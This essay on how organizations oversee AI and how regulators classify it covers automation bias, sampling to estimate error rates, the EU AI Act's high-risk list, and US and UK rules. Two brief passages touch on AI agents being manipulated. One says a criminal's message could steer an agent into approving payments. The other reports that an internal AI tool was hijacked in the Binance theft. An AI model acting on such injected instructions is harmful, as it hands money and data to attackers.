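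Cigna's doctors had little time, but reviewers with enough time also tend to accept advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced did so 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent. Wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists in many cases they could probably have graded correctly alone.

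Other experiments suggest that people don't trust software more than they trust other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. The problem may therefore be that people accept ready-made answers from any source, and software makes this worse by supplying far more of them than a colleague could.

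Better models may make the reviewer's job harder. A clerk who checks 200 invoices a day sees about four errors a day if 2 percent are wrong, but only two a week if 0.2 percent are. People struggle to stay alert for something that rarely happens. Airport security agencies deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans their staff watch. An office could plant errors in the same way. If clerks caught 30 of 50 planted errors and 60 real ones, the office could estimate that about 100 real errors had reached them and 40 had got through.

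Employers can also encourage staff to defer to software. UnitedHealth, another American insurer, owned a company whose software forecast how many days of nursing-home rehabilitation a patient would need. Ross and Herman (2023) reported in STAT, a health news site, that managers set staff a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the forecast, which is about four hours for a 17-day stay. UnitedHealth says the software guides its staff and does not decide coverage, but staff who have to meet such a target have little room to disagree with the forecast.

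### How much checking pays

In the Stanford playbook, projects in which people checked less of the AI's work had larger productivity gains. The median gain was 71 percent where the AI handled at least 80 percent of cases alone and people reviewed the exceptions, and 30 percent where a person approved every output. Pereira and colleagues caution that the two groups may have had different kinds of task, and organizations presumably let AI work alone mostly on easy ones.

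Productivity also doesn't measure errors, especially those that harm people outside the organization. Having staff review only exceptions works only if the system correctly identifies them. Suppose it passes 200 of 1,000 cases to staff and gets 2 percent of the other 800 wrong. Those 16 errors reach customers without any staff review. A reviewer who had to approve all 1,000 cases might catch some of the errors, or might work as fast as Cigna's reviewers and miss them.

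A random check of ordinary cases would take little extra work. Reviewing 5 percent of the 800 would add 40 cases to the staff's 200. Over 20,000 cases, the check would find about 16 errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. High volume makes routine systems easier to measure than almost any other use of AI, as long as someone reviews a sample.

The people most likely to insist on oversight can seem like obstacles. Pereira and colleagues found that 35 percent of resistance to AI projects came from legal, personnel, risk and compliance staff, and 23 percent from the people who would use the tool. They also found that security requirements had not stopped any project and had later let some handle sensitive data. But they sampled only successful projects, so they could not have seen any that security staff had stopped.

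### Checks that managers can't see

In DSIT's survey of British businesses, 84 percent of those using AI reported at least some human input or checking, 67 percent reported significant input or checking, and 2 percent reported none. The interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology at each firm, who knows the firm's rules better than what staff do in practice. However, Cawley (2026), in *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem*, reports that barely any workers verify what AI tells them. Both findings could be accurate if firms require checks that workers skip, or if people count a quick glance as checking.

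DSIT acknowledges that its survey can't detect AI that staff use without approval, and there seems to be a lot of it. Hale (2026) reports in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. Challapally and colleagues found that 40 percent of companies had bought a language model subscription, while workers at more than 90 percent of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work.

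Suppose a personnel officer at Tarrow Pumps pastes 80 job applications into a free chatbot and asks for a summary of each. The chatbot leaves a qualification out of one summary, and the applicant gets no interview. Tarrow has no contract with the chatbot's maker, has no copy of the summary and doesn't list the chatbot among its AI systems. Because the firm never approved the chatbot, its finance director could still truthfully tell an interviewer that staff check the output of every approved AI tool.

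Buying an approved chatbot would at least give Tarrow records to examine, while a ban might only lead staff to hide their AI use. But records help only if someone understands them. TechRadar's *Is AI really helping your SMB?* reports that a quarter of business leaders struggle to explain AI-generated results to the people they answer to, and that smaller firms now trust AI with audits and compliance. Some firms may therefore be using AI for the work that should catch AI's mistakes.

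### When one failure is enough

There is a good case for worrying more about frontier agents than about letter-sorting software. A letter scanner that fails can lose a letter, but an agent that can send email, change records and move money may do enormous damage before anyone reacts. The agent's owner also can't learn from thousands of small mistakes if the first serious one is ruinous.

Developers' testing before release covers only part of this danger, because customers decide what to connect an agent to. A model that is harmless when it drafts emails may be dangerous once it can read incoming messages and approve payments, since a criminal's message could influence a payment. Twenty connections that can each be switched on or off allow more than a million combinations, and each connection may allow more or less access. No developer can test them all, and a customer may not test the combination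 it uses.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 shows how large a single loss can be. Hackers took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. At an average loss of $10 per application, the housing office would need to process 630 million applications to cause the same loss.

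It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to AI. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The theft also provides little evidence about whether stronger models are more dangerous. The tool was presumably worth hijacking because of its position inside the company, and an older model in the same position might have served the thieves as well. A company that ranks its AI systems by how advanced they are could easily place such a tool near the bottom.

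Small errors can also add up to sums of this size. DWP's £9.5 billion of overpayments in one year exceeded the Binance theft, although they came from fraud and mistakes of every kind, spread over a very large number of claims. Large thefts and accumulated small errors need different controls. If Tarrow let an agent pay suppliers, it could limit each payment to $5,000 and the total to 20 payments a day, so that a hijacker could take at most $100,000 before the next morning's check. These limits would not help the housing office, where no single error costs more than $500.

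## Which deployments regulators notice

Regulators would uncover many hidden faults if they made offices check a sample of their AI's ordinary decisions, but they first have to know that a system exists. They usually notice a system because it runs on an unusually powerful model, has a sensitive purpose, belongs to an industry that already has a regulator, or prompts a complaint of harm. Routine administrative systems often meet none of these conditions.

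### Models trained with great computing power

The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's overview *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains. A model is a trained program such as GPT-5.2, and a system is a product that uses a model, or some simpler technique, to do a job.

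The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models there to publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which would take 10,000 chips about 12 days if each performed 10^15 operations a second. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its number of users.

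Computing power is a convenient trigger because developers can estimate it before they release a model, but it is not a measure of what customers do with the model. If the vendor of Tarrow's invoice software switched to a model above the threshold, these duties would fall on the model's developer, not on Tarrow. A program that ranks claims for housing support might need a ten-millionth of the computing power and still affect which families wait longest.

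Developers can show that they meet their duties by following a code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyzes the part of the code on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Under the code, developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, while an office that uses AI to sort letters has no comparable duties.

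### American controls on releases

The United States also focuses on the newest models, but so far through executive action. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published in the law and national security publication Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

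Anthropic's customers lost access to those models for 19 days. Firms that used them for complex coding, where the choice of model is often critical, probably suffered most. An office that sorted its mail with an older model had no reason to notice. Release controls therefore mainly affect organizations that use AI deeply.

Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

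The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could help someone whose benefit claim an agent wrongly deletes, because liability depends on harm and not only on how powerful the model is. It would probably help less when a letter waits in the wrong queue, since the office that set up the software may be at fault.

### Purposes on the high-risk list

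The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose. Annex III lists high-risk purposes in eight areas, including employment, essential services and benefits, policing and border control. A system with a listed purpose is normally high-risk, whichever model it uses. Its provider, usually the company that develops and sells it, must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and show that it is accurate.

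The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give dozens of examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. The draft counts software that classifies emergency calls by urgency as high-risk, even if a person decides which call to answer first. The same goes for software that sets the order of patients in an emergency department. The draft does not count software that books medical appointments, software that transcribes a panicked caller's words, or software that estimates how long a patient will need a bed.

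In hiring, the list covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. In public benefits, it covers systems that authorities use to evaluate eligibility or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The draft also counts software that flags applications for a fraud check, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment.

A provider can exempt a system with a listed purpose if it does one of four limited things:

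- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as by polishing the wording of a report.
- It detects departures from earlier decisions, without replacing a person's assessment or influencing it without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, such as by indexing or searching documents.

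The Commission wants these conditions read narrowly. In its example, a program that files visa documents under "travel itinerary" or "identity documents" can be exempt, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" cannot, because those labels evaluate the evidence.

The exemption never applies if a system with a listed purpose profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or behavior. Using applicants' age and spending to predict who will fall into debt is profiling, but grouping them by age isn't necessarily. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into small exempt parts if the parts together influence a decision.

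Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system. In an EU country, DWP's fraud model would still be on the high-risk list even if, as DWP says, a person always decides, because the Commission looks at what the system is for.

The exemption depends on the kind of task and requires no separate assessment of how much harm the system could do. This makes the rule easier to apply, but it can exempt a system whose rare mistakes seriously harm the people affected.

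### One benefits office and three programs

Suppose a public office in an EU country pays housing support and receives applications by letter. It might buy software that extracts dates from the letters, software that sorts the letters by urgency, or software that recommends which applications to refuse. The table shows how the draft guidelines would probably classify each one.

| Program | Probable classification | Main reason | Least clear point |
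|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts dates | Exempt | It turns free text into structured data | What happens if another program uses the dates to reject late claims |
| Orders letters by urgency | High-risk if it ranks applications | The order affects when people get help | Letters that aren't applications |
| Recommends refusal | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility | Very little |

The date program resembles the Commission's standard examples of narrow procedural tasks, which are exempt. It might instead fall outside the list, as does software that only suggests which official should handle an application. A provider must document and register an exempt system but not one that is off the list. The Commission treats translating benefit applications as exempt, and extracting dates seems closer to translation than to suggesting an official.

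But the dates may decide a case. Suppose applicants must write within 30 days of losing their home, and the program misreads 1 percent of dates in 10,000 letters. If a tenth of those mistakes make an on-time application look late, ten families could lose their claims. If the office connects the program to software that closes late claims, the combined system materially influences decisions, and the exemption should no longer apply. Yet a rule that only compares a date with a deadline may not be AI under the Act, and the draft doesn't clearly explain how to treat an AI system that supplies data to a non-AI rule.

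Software that sorts applications by urgency is harder to classify. The Commission counts software that ranks people for social housing or home care as high-risk, and it does not treat scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task. A program that reads applications and moves families facing eviction to the front would therefore be high-risk. It would probably also profile applicants, because it draws conclusions about their finances or health, and that would rule out any exemption.

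If the program ranks all the office's post, including complaints, changes of address and letters from people who already receive support, most of the letters don't ask the office to decide whether anyone is eligible. The Commission leaves software off the list if it identifies people who need preventive care, provided nobody uses the results to prioritize or exclude them. By analogy, a program like DWP's Vulnerability Scanner might be off the list if it only prompted an extra phone call and on it if it determined whose payment came first, and one program could easily do both.

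The refusal program is high-risk even if a caseworker signs every refusal. The Commission gives the example of software that analyzes an unemployment benefit claim and makes a recommendation to a case handler.

The draft is more lenient about summaries. Software that condenses medical reports for a benefits decision is exempt if it only summarizes and the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports. A caseworker who reads only the summary will not notice what it leaves out. The exemption is safest when the caseworker rereads every report in full, but then the software saves little time.

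### Chatbots without a stated purpose

Classifying products by purpose works best when each product has a specific purpose. Chatbots can be used for almost anything, so the European Commission proposes to look at how providers describe them. If a provider presents a product as suitable for every task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the product counts as high-risk. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising encourages them.

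This could bring many office assistants under the high-risk rules, or lead their providers to write clearer exclusions, which would shift more responsibility to customers. Suppose Tarrow were in the EU and its personnel officer pasted job applications into a chatbot whose provider had plainly excluded hiring. The Act can treat an organization as a system's provider, with a provider's duties, if it changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one. It is unclear whether one employee's unapproved use would count as Tarrow changing the purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when responsibility passes along the supply chain.

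### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The rules were postponed because national authorities were behind schedule, as were the technical standards providers could follow to show compliance. The European Parliament reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published one of the standards by October 2026.

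The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so developers of frontier models took on duties 28 months earlier than providers of hiring or benefits systems will.

A high-risk system on sale or in use before the new dates falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore use it indefinitely without these duties applying, which gives employers and vendors a reason to act before the new dates.

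The amendment's first draft would have stopped requiring providers to register exempt systems in a public EU database. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, EU data protection authorities advised against the change because it would undermine accountability and public trust. Legislators kept registration but shortened the form, deleting entries such as a brief summary of why the provider thinks its system is not high-risk. The public can still see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but authorities have to request the full reasoning.

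Another change affects almost every organization that uses AI. The Act originally required providers and users of any AI system to ensure that their staff understood the system well enough, but they now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The original requirement was one of the few duties likely to apply to a firm like Tarrow.

### American agencies and states

The United States has no national list of high-risk purposes, but the federal government has rules for its own use of AI. Under a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and give affected people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using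 the systems, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

The "principal basis" test for American agencies is narrower than the EU's test, and would probably cover the refusal program but not the date program. An agency could argue that the urgency program determines only when officials read a letter, not what they decide. It could even argue that its staff give the refusal program's recommendation little weight, a defence that wouldn't work in the EU.

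The federal inventory gives outsiders a long list of systems, but its entries are often incomplete. Castellacci found that only 44 percent of the 3,611 records show whether the agency bought or built the system. He could classify just 1,140 by purpose, technology and source, partly because some technologies didn't fit his categories. If agencies often leave out who made a system, the inventory is a weak basis for judging whether they have tested it properly.

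Several states regulate automated decisions by private companies, mostly in employment and other areas where a refusal can change someone's life. Since October 2025, California's civil rights rules have made clear that discrimination law applies to automated hiring tools and have required employers to keep related records for four years. Separate California privacy rules give companies until January 2027 to begin telling people when technology replaces human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell workers when they use AI in hiring or promotion. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

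These laws focus on the decision, so they share a weakness with the federal test. They may not apply to a landlord's software that delays half of the applications until the flat is taken, though they clearly apply to software that rejects applicants.

### Britain's register

Britain has no general AI law like the EU's, but central government departments must publish records of their algorithmic tools. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The standard covers algorithms in general, so it would include a tool like Cigna's PxDx.

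The register was nearly empty for its first two years. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous year. By August 2026 there were 141. The US inventory is about 26 times as long, but agencies there report nearly all their AI, including small internal tools. The British register would probably omit the benefits office's date program and include the refusal program. It would include the urgency program only if officials thought the order of the letters influenced decisions.

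Departments also decide what to look for. The government promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the tools it had identified in departments by March 2025, and *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that it did. The promise did not cover the departments' associated public bodies or any unidentified tools.

Researchers can't easily use the published records. Castellacci notes that nobody can download the whole register, so readers have to open the records one at a time. At 20 minutes each, reading all 141 would take 47 hours. A journalist who already suspects a tool can find its record, but comparing error rates across departments would be slow even if every record included them.

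### When a scribe is a medical device

Health care already has regulators that check products before hospitals can use them, but their authority depends on whether a product is a medical device. AI scribes are hard to classify because their makers sell them to save time on paperwork, but the notes they draft can affect treatment.

Regulators differ on when an AI scribe counts as a medical device. American law has excluded software for administrative support from the definition of a device since 2016, and scribe makers generally sell their products without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. NHS England, which runs England's public health service, took a stricter view in April 2025 guidance, advising that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarize a consultation would probably count as a device. Australia's regulator treats a scribe as a device if it adds clinical judgment,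 such as proposing a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned, but not if it only records what the doctor and patient said.

The same product could therefore be an office tool in Boston and a medical device in Birmingham. The Australian test is easy to explain, but it depends on what the maker intends a product to do, and much of the risk comes from what the product leaves out. For example, a scribe that fails to record a patient's allergy can put the patient at risk without proposing anything.

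Under the EU's AI Act, a scribe that counts as a medical device is high-risk only if the device rules also require an outside body to assess it. A simple scribe that its maker may certify without outside help would avoid the high-risk duties. Software that looks for strokes in brain scans is much more likely to need an outside assessment, because it directly informs urgent treatment.

### After somebody complains

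Complaints could in principle bring any of these systems to a regulator's attention. Once a national authority in the EU has a reason to look, it can re-examine a system that its provider has classed as exempt, order changes, and fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The 2026 amendment also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documents about a system through these authorities.

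Applicants rarely know that software delayed their letters. The EU database and the British register help only applicants who know which product the office uses. Data protection law gives Europeans rights against decisions made entirely by machines, but a program that sorts letters makes no decision. Cigna's patients, by contrast, received denials they could appeal.

### Whether frontier models get too much attention

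Critics of current policy can point out that most organizations use AI for writing, searching and paperwork, while the most urgent rules concern a handful of model developers. The EU's duties for frontier models already apply, but its duties for benefits systems have been delayed until the end of 2027. In the United States, federal officials had two commercial models withdrawn in 2026, but no national law requires private landlords or employers to test the software they use to rank applicants.

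Defenders of frontier regulation reply that rare, severe harms need rules in advance, because a court case will not repair the damage if a model helps someone attack a power grid. There are also few frontier developers to supervise, and when one fixes a flaw in its model, the fix reaches every product built on it. Routine uses already fall under laws on discrimination, data protection, insurance and medical devices.

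Routine administrative use and frontier models might cause similar average harm. In the earlier housing example, errors cost families $1 million a year at one office, so a thousand such offices would cause $1 billion of harm a year. A 1 percent yearly chance of a frontier accident costing $100 billion would cause the same average loss. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why average harm alone can't settle which deployments regulators should focus on. Regulators can measure the offices' errors by sampling letters and then fix them, but they might wait decades to learn whether the 1 percent estimate was right. That uncertainty favors acting early on frontier models, before there is a record of accidents.

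Existing law does not necessarily cover routine uses. Most of the laws apply to a decision, such as a denial or a failure to hire. They apply much less clearly to the steps before it, such as putting letters in order, summarizing a file or entering a date in a database. The EU's draft guidelines go further than the American rules by treating ranking as influence on a decision, but they depend on providers to classify their own systems honestly. EU legislators acknowledged in the 2026 amendment that biased software for assessing permits and licences can shut groups out of public services, but many such permits are not on the high-risk list.

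The two kinds of supervision can use different staff. Testing frontier models takes specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, while checking a benefits office mostly takes someone who can read 500 letters and compare them with what the software did. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most benefits and hiring systems. A government could keep its current controls on frontier models and still require large public offices to publish an error rate, measured on a sample, for software that sorts, summarizes or extracts information from people's claims. The main obstacle would be the number of offices, since a country may have thousands of them but at most a few frontier developers.
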